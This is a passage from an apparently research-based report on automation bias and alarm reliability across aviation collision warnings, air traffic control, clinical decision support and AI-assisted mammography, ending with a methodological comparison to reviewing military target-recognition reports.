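Even an extremely good detector gives mostly false alarms if the hazard is rare enough. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, applied this argument to warnings for car drivers. They proposed judging a warning by its posterior probability (also called positive predictive value), the chance that a collision is coming when the alarm sounds.

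Suppose software examines 100,000 encounters, 10 of which would end in a collision if nobody acted. It detects 99.9 percent of the hazards and gives a false alarm in 0.1 percent of the harmless encounters. Its sensitivity (d') is 6.2, more than twice that of the machine in the 10,000-object example. It still produces about 100 false alarms and 10 correct alerts, so only 9 percent of its alerts are correct.

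A designer could raise the threshold until half the alerts were correct. If the bell curves of signal detection theory are still accurate that far into their tails, the software would miss 7 real hazards in every 1,000 instead of 1. Waiting longer before each alert would also help, because the paths become easier to predict, but it leaves less time to act. In *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids*, Jones calls this a fundamental trade-off in collision warnings.

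The real figures for TCAS are more lopsided than the example. Katz and colleagues put the current rate of mid-air collisions at about one per 650 million flight hours of jet transport. They cite simulations in which TCAS reduces the risk about 62-fold when both aircraft have it and respond, and about 8-fold when only one has it. Without TCAS, the rate might therefore be one collision per 10 million hours using the 62-fold figure, or one per 81 million using the 8-fold figure. Michalski and Drozdowski found 1,256 initial RAs in just over nine million flight hours, or about one every 7,200 hours. At those rates, between one RA in 1,500 and one in 11,000 would have prevented a collision. This estimate is only rough because it combines worldwide collisions with European alerts.

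Pilots should still obey such an alert, because a needless climb of a few hundred feet does very little harm. If the odds are 1,500 to 1 against a collision, obeying is the better choice as long as a collision is more than 1,500 times as bad as a needless climb.

### Looking for a cry-wolf effect

Air traffic controllers' radar screens show a similar warning, called a conflict alert, when ground software predicts that two aircraft will come too close. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62 percent of conflict alerts in US en-route control were nuisances. The figure was 91 percent for warnings that an aircraft was too low. Because they based these estimates partly on how often and when controllers responded, the figures are not independent evidence that controllers were right to ignore those alerts.

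Some systems have far higher false alarm rates. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) reports that experts reviewed 315 conflict alerts that one system in West African upper airspace produced over 11 months. They classified 313 as false, so a controller who dismissed every alert without looking would have been right more than 99 percent of the time.

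*Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) concluded that the cry-wolf effect, in which people respond late or stop responding after many false alarms, "appeared to be absent" in radar records of 497 US conflict alerts. The researchers classified each alert as true or false and checked whether an aircraft then changed course, how long the response took and whether the aircraft came too close. They found that 47 percent of the alerts were false. Facilities with more false alerts did not leave more true alerts unanswered or respond more slowly, and aircraft did not come too close more often.

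The likely reason is that these controllers did not depend on the alert. They were already watching the same traffic and often began to act before the alert appeared, so they could dismiss a false one with one more glance. Someone who reviews target reports usually hasn't been following the scene this way, because the software searches the imagery and the reviewer sees only what it flags.

More than half of the alerts in this study were true, so a cry-wolf effect might still appear at the West African rate. The study compared different facilities rather than the same controllers before and after a change, and facilities with many false alerts may also differ in traffic or staff. The study is good evidence that false alarms do not always make professionals stop responding, but weak evidence about a system in which 15 percent of the reports are correct.

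### False alarms, misses and the aid that is worse than none

Laboratory experiments have found effects that did not appear in the radar records. Christopher Wickens, Stephen Dixon and their colleagues ran a series of these experiments, in which people controlled a simulated drone with the help of imperfect alerts. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005), they also analysed where the participants looked. In *Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (Wickens, Dixon and Johnson, 2006), the software searched for military targets alongside the operator, and the researchers varied its reliability and threshold.

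This work is based on the idea that false alarms and misses affect operators differently. Frequent false alarms weaken compliance, so operators respond to alerts more slowly or check them first. Frequent misses weaken reliance, so operators keep watching the raw data while the aid is silent, which leaves less attention for flying the drone.

Compliance and reliance are not completely separate. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007), in *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, gave 32 students a tracking task and an aid that monitored a second display for faults. An aid prone to misses seemed to reduce only reliance. An aid prone to false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance, and harmed overall performance more. False alarms may reduce trust in the aid as a whole because they are hard to overlook, whereas an operator may never discover a miss.

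In target recognition, lower compliance can be sensible, as when a reviewer becomes slower to accept "tank" labels after many have turned out to be tractors. It does harm when the reviewer treats correct reports like false ones, or goes back to searching every image by hand when the software was meant to save that work. Designers who lower the threshold to avoid missing targets should account for both harms.

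An aid can also be so unreliable that people do better without it. In *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, Wickens and Dixon (2007) combined results from 20 studies and estimated that this happens below a reliability of about 70 percent, plus or minus about 14 points. People could ignore such an aid, but when they have a second task to perform, they rely on it to free their attention. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, Wickens and Colcombe (2007) put the threshold slightly higher, at about 75 percent, and also warn that people may go on depending on an aid that falls below it.

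The 70 percent crossover is a poor pass mark for target recognition software. Reliability in these experiments is the share of all the aid's judgments that are correct, and faults and targets are much more common in the experiments than in the field. The machine in the 10,000-object example judged 95 percent of objects correctly, far above the crossover, but only 15 percent of its target reports were right.

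### The false engine-fire message

In one of the best-known cockpit experiments on automation bias, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998, *Automation Bias*) tested whether 25 airline pilots would check an alarm against other instruments. During a simulator flight, the computer display reported an engine fire, but the other indications that should accompany a fire were normal. Nearly every pilot shut the engine down anyway.

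Afterwards, the pilots said they would not shut down an engine on the basis of such a message alone. About two thirds also remembered seeing at least one confirming sign that had not been there. A reviewer who tells an inquiry in good faith that they checked a target against other evidence could be making the same mistake. The inquiry could verify the reviewer's account only with a record of what was on the screen and what the reviewer opened.

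This result is closer to a confirmation step than anything in the TCAS data. Unlike the Patriot crew in 2003, these pilots had an independent check, since other instruments showed contradicting evidence that took little time to read. But pilots train to act quickly on an engine fire, and shutting down one engine of an airliner is usually survivable, while a real fire may not be. Some of them may have made a defensible choice under uncertainty, though the false memories suggest that many felt certain.

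Adding a second person does not seem to solve the problem. In a later simulator study, *Aircrews and Automation Bias* (2001), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that two-person crews made about as many such errors as pilots flying alone. When a message is wrong, both people read the same wrong information, and each may assume that the other has checked it.

### How often pilots follow TCAS

Michalski and Drozdowski's study is the most detailed published measurement of how pilots actually respond to resolution advisories (RAs). They used a year of radar data from the busiest European airspace, where aircraft automatically transmit each RA to the ground. They examined 1,176 first RAs that lasted at least eight seconds, but could not assess 144 of them because the transmitted message left out the speed limit that the pilot had to respect.

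Eight seconds after the start of the resolution advisory (RA), pilots had correctly followed 38 percent of the remaining RAs by Method A and 55 percent by Method B. Method A compares the aircraft's vertical speed with a fixed requirement. Method B compares it with what a pilot could have achieved by then, given five seconds to react and an ordinary acceleration of a quarter of the force of gravity.

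| Response eight seconds after the RA | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Followed correctly | 38% | 55% |
| Too weak | 24% | 31% |
| Anything else | 38% | 14% |

Method A is too strict for some cases. Suppose an aircraft is climbing at 1,000 feet a minute when the pilot receives an instruction to descend at 1,500. After five seconds to react and three of ordinary acceleration, it is descending at only about 450 feet a minute, so Method A does not count this standard response as correct. Method A also classified 34 percent of responses as going the opposite way, a figure Michalski and Drozdowski suspect is too high. When pilots are allowed 12 seconds, the two methods give nearly the same result, 55 and 54 percent.

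When a resolution advisory (RA) called for a climb or descent rather than levelling off, pilots followed it correctly no more than a third of the time, whichever method and time the researchers used. When the software strengthened or reversed its first instruction because the first manoeuvre was not working, more than half the responses were wrong. Airline pilots did better than business, cargo and military crews.

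In an older study of the Boston area, cited in *Game theoretic modeling of pilot behavior during mid-air encounters* (2011), pilots met the design assumptions even less often, in 13 percent of RAs. They moved in the right direction but too slowly or gently in 64 percent, and in the opposite direction in 23 percent. Some pilots in the last group may have been flying under visual rules, with the other aircraft in sight.

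Pilots report following RAs more often than radar data shows. EUROCONTROL and IATA's *TCAS RA Not Followed* reports a survey of 3,800 pilots from 95 countries in which 15 percent of RAs were not followed. The most common reason, in 45 percent of those cases, was that the pilot could see the other aircraft. Part of the gap between the survey and the radar data comes from how "following" is defined, because a pilot who descended too gently would probably count that as following the instruction. By Method B, about 86 percent of responses were either correct or too weak, which is close to the 85 percent that pilots reported following.

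Pilots probably don't disregard RAs only because they can see the other aircraft. Seeing it is easier at low altitude, where aircraft approach each other more slowly, so if that were the only reason, pilots would be expected to disregard more RAs there. But Michalski and Drozdowski also found many RAs at high altitude that pilots did not follow or followed incorrectly. Above 29,000 feet, pilots correctly followed only 4 of 28 instructions to climb. The reason cannot be determined from radar, and the study did not investigate it, so the low rates do not prove that pilots have learned to distrust TCAS because of needless alerts.

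No newer compliance rate has replaced these. In 2025 IATA added Method B to the system in which airlines pool flight-recorder data, which is more precise than radar data, but its annual report gives no overall result. A 2015 EUROCONTROL review does show the consequences of a poor response. Of 90 cases in which aircraft had come too close en route, it rated seven as the most severe, and in two of those a crew had not followed an RA. Every barrier the reviewers counted had failed in both cases, and only luck prevented a collision.

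### Testing the software and the pilot together

At the current rate, a jet collision occurs about once every nine years worldwide. That is too rare for engineers to compare two versions of TCAS by counting accidents, so they use simulation to estimate the protection each version provides, in four steps.

Engineers first use large amounts of recorded radar data to build an encounter model, a statistical description of how aircraft behave when they come near each other. A computer can then use the model to generate as many realistic encounters as the engineers need, including rare ones. After an early British trial of TCAS, the CAA, the national aviation regulator, judged models based on ground radar satisfactory for studying the system's general behaviour.

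They then add a model of the pilot. The standard model pilot reacts after five seconds and accelerates at a quarter of the force of gravity. For any later RA in the same encounter, the International Civil Aviation Organization expects a response within 2.5 seconds. Designers of ACAS X, the successor to TCAS, used a random delay instead of a fixed one when they calculated the system's instructions. They also assigned a small penalty to each RA and a very large one to each collision, and had a computer find the policy with the lowest expected total. A regulator can therefore inspect the numbers that set the balance between safety and needless alerts.

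In the third step, the engineers run every encounter with and without the system. The risk ratio is the probability of a near collision with the system divided by the probability without it. A near collision is usually defined as passing within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. An eightfold reduction is a risk ratio of 0.125, and a ratio above 1 would mean that the system caused more near collisions than it prevented.

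The pilot model matters a great deal here. Suppose that the ratio is 0.125 when the pilot responds as designed and 1 when the pilot does nothing. If pilots respond in a share p of encounters, the overall ratio is

p × 0.125 + (1 − p) × 1

With Method B's 55 percent, the ratio is 0.52, so the eightfold reduction shrinks to less than twofold. If weak responses worked as well as correct ones, p would be 86 percent and the ratio about 0.24. The true ratio is probably between these two values, though responses in the wrong direction could make it worse. Perfect software would not help much, because if 45 percent of pilots did nothing, the ratio could not fall below 0.45.

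Giving pilots more instructions can reduce safety. *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories* (2022) examines what happens if a system issues speed instructions as well as vertical and horizontal ones. It assumes that each extra instruction makes a pilot less likely to carry out any given one. Under its formula, if 10 percent of pilots respond to no instructions, a pilot has a 68 percent chance of carrying out each of two simultaneous instructions and a 54 percent chance of carrying out each of three. A pilot given three might change only speed, which does little to avoid an imminent collision. These percentages are assumed rather than measured, but testing the software alone would not have revealed the problem.

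The last step is to watch real flights and correct the model. Olszta and Olson analysed 36,689 RAs from five busy US terminal areas, collected under a Federal Aviation Administration monitoring programme, to find out which were unnecessary. Michalski and Drozdowski also found that TCAS was switched off, broken or missing on 1.4 percent of European airline flights. On another 0.6 percent, it was set to give traffic alerts but no RAs, and the researchers believe crew error caused most of these cases.

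Sometimes the authorities change pilots' instructions to fit the model instead. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after one crew followed an RA to descend and the other disregarded an RA to climb, descending on the controller's instructions. *Understanding Realistic Attacks on Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2020) notes that the aircraft would have separated if both crews had followed TCAS, and that until then it was unclear whether TCAS or the controller took precedence. The investigators recommended requiring pilots to follow RAs unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Twenty years later, the European data show that a rule alone does not make pilots respond as the simulations assume.

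### What carries over to targeting

A military could follow almost the same steps in the same order. It could build scenarios from recorded missions, including the many uneventful ones, and run its recognition software on them. It could then apply acceptance rates measured with real reviewers under realistic deadlines, and calculate how many wrong identifications would lead to an attack with and without the confirmation step. In the 10,000-object example, the better reviewer has a risk ratio of 0.2 and the weaker one 0.5, and each also rejects a tenth of the real targets. When the Army assumed that Patriot crews would compensate for the software's errors, it was in effect assuming a risk ratio near zero, which nobody had calculated.

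Pilots have a duty to obey a resolution advisory because it leaves no time for verification, so the ideal compliance rate is close to 100 percent and any shortfall counts as a failure. Reviewers of target reports, by contrast, are expected to reject some of them. Testers therefore need separate acceptance rates for true and false reports, which aviation's compliance figures do not include.

Acting on a false alarm is also more dangerous in targeting than in aviation. A pilot who obeys a needless RA disturbs the flight for a minute, while a reviewer who approves a false target may kill the people in it. The reasoning that justifies obeying an alert when the odds are 1,500 to 1 against its being needed therefore does not justify approving a strike on weak evidence. It applies better to a warning that a target may be a school, because acting on a false warning usually causes only a delay.

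Aircraft also cooperate with TCAS by carrying transponders so that others can find them, and next year's traffic will mostly resemble last year's. An enemy hides, uses decoys and changes tactics once a system becomes known, so scenarios drawn from past missions will tend to overstate how well the software will perform. Deception can also affect the operator's trust. *Understanding Realistic Attacks on Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* cites a simulator study in which crews who believed that TCAS was malfunctioning tended to limit it to traffic alerts or put it on standby. A risk ratio for targeting would need a separate result for each of a range of assumptions about the enemy.

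Monitoring is the hardest part of the aviation system for a military to copy. After an RA, radar shows where both aircraft went and how closely they passed, whether or not the pilot obeyed. After a strike, the attacker may never learn who was in the vehicle, and after a report is rejected, it may never check what the object was. A military would have to follow up a random sample of both strikes and rejected reports to measure its reviewers as EUROCONTROL measured pilots.

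## What clinical decision support shows about accepting and overriding machine advice

Clinical decision support is software that advises doctors and nurses about individual patients, for example by warning that two drugs interact or by marking a suspicious area on an X-ray. Doctors override most drug warnings, in some hospitals more than nine out of ten. In experiments, radiologists reading mammograms (breast X-rays) tend to make the opposite mistake, accepting wrong suggestions and overlooking cancers that the software did not mark. Yet in a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, screening with software found more cancers than screening without it and caused no more false alarms.

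Researchers can count many of these errors because the correct diagnosis often becomes known later. A biopsy shows whether a suspicious area was cancer, and a missed tumour may cause symptoms before the next screening. Responses to drug warnings are harder to score. Most risky prescriptions do no harm, so the absence of harm does not prove that the doctor was right to ignore the warning.

### How often doctors override drug warnings

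When a doctor enters a prescription, hospital software compares it with the patient's other drugs, allergies and medical record. If it finds a conflict, it interrupts with an alert. The doctor can accept the alert by changing the prescription, or override it and carry on, sometimes after choosing a reason from a menu.

In 2006, van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed the early research and found that doctors overrode between 49 and 96 percent of drug safety alerts. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* gives the same range for drug interaction alerts, with a median of 87 percent, but attributes the range to Phansalkar and colleagues. Two recent studies found rates near the top of that range. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2023) found that doctors at one hospital overrode 92 percent of 7,098 interaction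 alerts. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (2022) reports an override rate of 95 percent for 4.4 million alerts of all kinds at two Saudi hospitals, where the software produced more than three alerts for every inpatient drug order.

Many of these alerts deserve to be overridden. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) describes an alert that tells doctors to verify a new patient's home medicines but also appears when a doctor opens the task before the pharmacist has finished their part. At another hospital, staff received an average of 48 alerts per admission, and reviewers later judged 92 percent of them clinically insignificant. The hospital withdrew the system and redesigned it. The new version produced 75 percent fewer alerts, and doctors accepted them more readily.

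Doctors override narrower alerts less often. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) studied a warning for patients whose genes make them break down certain painkillers slowly. Doctors overrode 882 of 2,361 alerts, or 37 percent. The yearly rate stayed between 34 and 40 percent from 2020 to 2024, so these doctors did not grow steadily more dismissive. Emergency doctors overrode 4 percent of their alerts, and rheumatologists overrode 57 percent.

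Much of the variation seems to come from what doctors knew about the patient. They overrode 60 percent of the alerts when the patient had taken this type of painkiller before, and about 4 percent when the patient had not. Doctors may have reasoned that a patient who had tolerated the drug once would tolerate it again. That reasoning would be an independent check, though the counts do not establish that it was sound in each case.

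### Judging each override

An override rate measures how often people reject the machine's advice, not how often they are right to do so. Suppose two hospitals each have 1,000 alerts, of which 100 warn of a real danger, and doctors at both override 900, a rate of 90 percent. At the first hospital, the doctors accept the 100 alerts that matter. At the second, they accept 100 at random, so they heed about 10 of the real dangers and dismiss about 90.

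Experts can tell them apart by reading the patients' records and judging whether each override was justified. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* did this for primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals, where doctors had overridden 60 percent of 24,849 drug interaction alerts over three years. The researchers took eight overrides at random from each of the 62 people who overrode alerts most often. They judged 338 of the 496 overrides, or 68 percent, appropriate. The other 158 included 34 that put patients at risk of serotonin syndrome, a dangerous drug reaction, and 26 that put them at risk of heart damage.

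The share of overrides that were appropriate can also mislead. At the second hospital in the example, the experts would judge 810 of the 900 overrides appropriate, or 90 percent, even though the doctors had dismissed 90 percent of the real dangers. Reviewers also need to know the share of important alerts that doctors override, which they can calculate only if they review the accepted alerts as well.

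The Harvard figures show how much this matters. If 32 percent of all overrides were inappropriate, as in the sample, doctors inappropriately overrode about 4,700 alerts. They accepted about 9,900. If every acceptance was right, they overrode 32 percent of the alerts they should have accepted, but if only half were right, they overrode 49 percent. Both estimates are probably too high, because the sample came from the doctors who overrode alerts most often.

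Expert review is also limited because the experts give an opinion about risk, with more time than the prescriber had, and an override they judge unjustified may never harm anyone. But it helps identify which alerts doctors wrongly dismiss. At the Saudi hospitals, where experts judged 307 alerts, these were most often drug allergy warnings. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) warns that false alerts can make overriding a habit. Researchers did not find this cry-wolf effect among American air traffic controllers.

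### A sepsis alarm in hundreds of hospitals

Doctors can also use poor software for years without noticing how poor it is. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes hospital record software, released a model that regularly scores each patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the model before anyone had tested it independently.

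*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes the test that followed, which covered 38,455 hospital stays. The model detected 33 percent of sepsis cases (its "sensitivity" in medical papers, which means detection probability, not d'), and its positive predictive value was 12 percent. It also flagged 17 percent of patients without sepsis, so an alert only about doubled the odds that a patient had it. Sánchez points out that clinicians see alerts one patient at a time and cannot judge a model's performance across a population.

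In other tests, the chance that the model scored a patient with sepsis higher than one without it ranged from 47 to 83 percent, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026). Guessing would give 50 percent.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) explain in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that using antibiotic orders as an input likely weakened the sepsis model. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection. The order could then trigger an alert, which the doctor could take as confirmation of that suspicion.

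Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which each hospital can adjust to its own past patients. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 visits at four US health systems. For each system, they set the threshold so that the model would detect 60 percent of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
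| Chance of scoring a sepsis patient above another patient | 82% | 85% | 90% | 92% |
| Threshold score | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Other patients flagged | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The second version did better than the first at all four health systems. At the same detection rate, the first version's positive predictive value was 7 to 14 percent. The second version was best at distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without it at MetroHealth, but an alert there was less likely to be correct than one in Oregon, because sepsis was less common. The threshold scores also differ so much between sites that a hospital cannot safely copy another's setting.

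These figures count each patient once, at the first high score. The model produces a new score every 15 minutes, and a nurse who sees a high one may want to know whether the patient will soon develop sepsis. Only 2 to 4 percent of high scores were followed by sepsis within four hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours would reduce interruptions but would not make the remaining alerts more accurate.

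The 60 percent detection rate also excludes patients who developed sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available, because the model's early scores are unreliable. These patients made up 30 percent of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If none of them received a useful alert, the model detected about 42 percent of all cases.

Finally, the software may have influenced the records that researchers used to score it. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered cultures and antibiotics, among other criteria. An alert can prompt those orders, which can make a false alarm look correct. If the software misses a case and nobody treats it, the miss isn't counted. The researchers found no change in the rate of sepsis after the new version was introduced, which makes a large distortion less likely. They did not study whether the alerts saved lives.

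### Cancers that the software did not mark

In image reading, researchers can measure doctors' errors directly by using past cases whose outcome is known. In a reader study, several radiologists judge the same cases with and without the aid. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) describes a typical design, with equal numbers of mammograms from women with cancer and from women who were still healthy after two years. Radiologists read the mammograms first without AI and then with it at least six weeks later, to allow time to forget the images.

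Using the same cases each time removes differences in difficulty that could hide the aid's effect. But half the images in such a study contain cancer, compared with about 5 in 1,000 in ordinary screening, and the readers know that no patient depends on their answers. As with the hallway shooting experiment, the error rates may be different in real use.

Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, tested software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. Twenty readers saw its output while deciding which women to recall for further tests in 60 cases, 30 of them with cancer. The researchers had chosen the cases so that the output was wrong for half of the cancers. Another 19 readers judged the same cases without the output. The readers with the output found a smaller share of the cancers,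 and the gap was widest for cancers the software had failed to mark.

Readers apparently took the missing prompt to mean that the area was normal, much as volunteers in the Canadian games took a missing blue dot to mean an enemy. However, the two groups were made up of different people, so differences in skill could explain some of the gap.

A more recent experiment, described by Sánchez, avoids that problem. Ten British breast-screening readers each interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI while researchers tracked their eyes. Of the cancers that the AI missed, the readers found a median of 71 percent when working without it and 39 percent when working with it. Their gaze changed only when the AI's prompts were wrong.

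An average across all cases can hide such effects. Alberdi told AuntMinnieEurope that in another set of readings, the prompts made no overall difference to detection. A closer analysis showed that they helped in some cases and did harm in others, depending on the reader's skill and the difficulty of the case.

Warnings about the software's errors can help if they are strong enough. In *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, telling participants about the costs of relying on prompts made no difference at first. A stronger warning with fuller instructions reduced over-reliance, including when cancers were rarer.

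### Wrong suggestions and experience

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues gave radiologists a suggested rating instead of a mark. The 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. They believed a new AI system had produced the suggestions, but the researchers had written them. To build trust, the researchers made the first ten suggestions correct. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

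| Experience | Readers | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists gave the right rating less than half the time after a wrong suggestion. Experience seems to have helped, but the very experienced group had only five people, according to figures from RSNA, the radiological society that published the study.

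The table does not show how much the wrong suggestions reduced accuracy, because it has no column for the radiologists' accuracy without advice. If the inexperienced group would have rated 60 percent correctly unaided, right suggestions raised its accuracy by 20 percentage points and wrong ones lowered it by 40. Requiring an exact match on the scale is also strict, since neighbouring ratings can lead to the same treatment. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) instead groups the ratings by what a doctor would do next. It counts any response that matches the AI's wrong suggestion as automation bias, even if the person would have given the same answer unaided.

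In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers checked 20 brain scans, with and without AI, for aneurysms, which are weak, bulging sections of artery. Inexperienced readers rated scans as normal in 19 of 30 readings when working alone, but in only 7 of 30 when the AI had falsely marked an aneurysm. The number fell from 18 to 14 among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 among very experienced ones. With only nine readers, one unusual person could change these results substantially.

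Larger studies of other tasks also suggest that expertise protects people from misplaced trust. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes an experiment in which almost 800 people, from members of the public to primary care doctors, used an AI tool that assessed skin conditions and explained its reasoning. Persuasive explanations made laypeople trust the tool more whether or not it was right. The effect was much weaker, but still present, among people with clinical training.

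Experts may also gain less from good advice. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025), suggestions from language models improved the diagnoses of less experienced doctors but not those of specialists. If a hospital gave the software only to its most experienced staff, it might avoid many of the software's errors but lose much of the benefit.

### The Swedish screening trial

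Reader studies measure how people respond to a wrong suggestion, but only a trial with real patients can show whether clinicians and software together find more disease. The largest such trial, MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to AI-supported screening or to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every examination. Its final results appear in Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

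The AI scored each examination from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The trial therefore compared two complete procedures, not the same radiologists with and without an aid. A low score for a woman with cancer could do harm in two ways, because the tumour could go unmarked and only one radiologist would read the examination.

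Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and cut the number of readings by 44 percent. Screening correctly cleared 98.5 percent of women without cancer, both with and without AI.

The researchers then followed the women for two years to count interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings. There were 82 in the AI group and 93 in the other. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* presents this as 12 percent fewer missed cancers, but the difference could easily be due to chance, since the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 35 percent fewer to 18 percent more. The researchers had decided in advance to call the procedure non-inferior if they could rule out an increase of more than 20 percent, which they did.

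With AI, the share of all cancers found at screening rose from 73.8 to 80.5 percent, which implies that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it. Screening with AI therefore found about 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the additional tumours would probably have caused symptoms only after more than two years, and some might never have caused any. A European expert panel, in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026), considers a real benefit more likely, because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive but had not spread to the lymph nodes. The trial cannot settle whether the benefit is real because it did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

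The good result is consistent with the reader studies. Suppose the software marks 90 of every 100 cancers. If radiologists find 39 percent of the ten unmarked cancers instead of 71 percent, as in the eye-tracking study, they miss about three more. The marks make up for this if they raise detection of the other 90 by four percentage points. But if the software fails on half of the cancers, as in Alberdi and colleagues' test, radiologists miss 16 more in every 100, and the marks would have to raise detection of the other 50 by 32 points to compensate.

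Whether an aid helps overall thus depends heavily on how often it is wrong where people use it. MASAI tested one AI system in one country's screening programme. The European panel also cites two non-randomised studies in which AI raised detection by 17 and 18 percent.

### Looking back at missed cancers

A biopsy can correct a false alarm, but only for women whom a radiologist recalls. A study that relied on biopsies alone would record no missed cancers. The two years of follow-up in MASAI can reveal them because they also cover women whose examinations both the software and the radiologist had passed as normal.

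Even so, an interval cancer is not always an error. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the screening images of 119 Swiss women who later developed interval cancers. They saw signs of cancer in only 37, or 31 percent. The other tumours may have been invisible or not yet present. Even 31 percent could be too high, because a tumour is easier to see when one knows it should be there.

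Such cases can also show whether software makes up for its users' errors. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* (2026) compared two versions of one product on past Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave its highest score to 93.5 percent of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1 percent. For interval cancers, which radiologists had missed, the figure stayed at about 45 percent.

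Hiding the software's answer can keep it from influencing radiologists' first judgment. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (2026) describes a Swedish study in which two radiologists read each examination without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was high enough, the case went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This arrangement did better than conventional reading, but it saves less labour than the one in MASAI because two radiologists still read every examination.

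### Doctors given wrong advice by a language model

A reader study with planted errors can also randomly assign which doctors receive the bad advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports such a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course on using AI and questioning its answers. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT if they wished. For half the doctors, the researchers had put serious errors into the advice for three cases.

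Doctors given the original advice scored 84.9 percent on average, and those given the altered advice scored 73.3 percent. If the errors affected scores only on the three cases with altered advice, they lowered those scores by about 23 percentage points. The doctors did not catch all the errors, even though they had more than 12 minutes per case and so were not under severe time pressure.

The course evidently did not prevent the mistakes, but we can't tell from the trial whether it reduced them, because every participant had taken it. The comparison group received good advice rather than no advice, so the gap between the groups combines the harm of bad advice with the benefit of good advice, as in Dratsch's study.

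*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), a follow-up study, tested a remedy. In it, 72 trained doctors judged six cases with advice from ChatGPT, which again contained errors in three. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard tests, along with a rating and a coloured traffic light for the advice in each case. They scored 7.6 points higher than the others. The ratings came from three other language models, so the nudge also gave the doctors a second opinion. It would help less with an error that all the models shared.

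People may follow wrong advice whether it comes from a machine or a person. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether researchers attributed it to an AI or a human expert. Doctors can also fail to benefit from good advice. In Goh, Gallo and colleagues' *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), 50 doctors scored a median of 76 percent with access to GPT-4 and 74 percent without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. The trial did not measure why the doctors gained so little.

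Results are better when the software itself produces the errors. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which cardiologists found clinically significant false statements in 6.5 percent of a model's responses. They identified most of the false statements, and their assessments contained fewer errors with the model than without it. The 6.5 percent is based on the cardiologists' own reports, so it excludes any false statements they missed.

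*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026), another randomised trial, found that researchers could not distinguish the notes of doctors who had received a chatbot's report from those of doctors who had not. This suggests that doctors did not copy the report wholesale, but the result would have been the same if they had ignored it.

### Whether doctors lose skill

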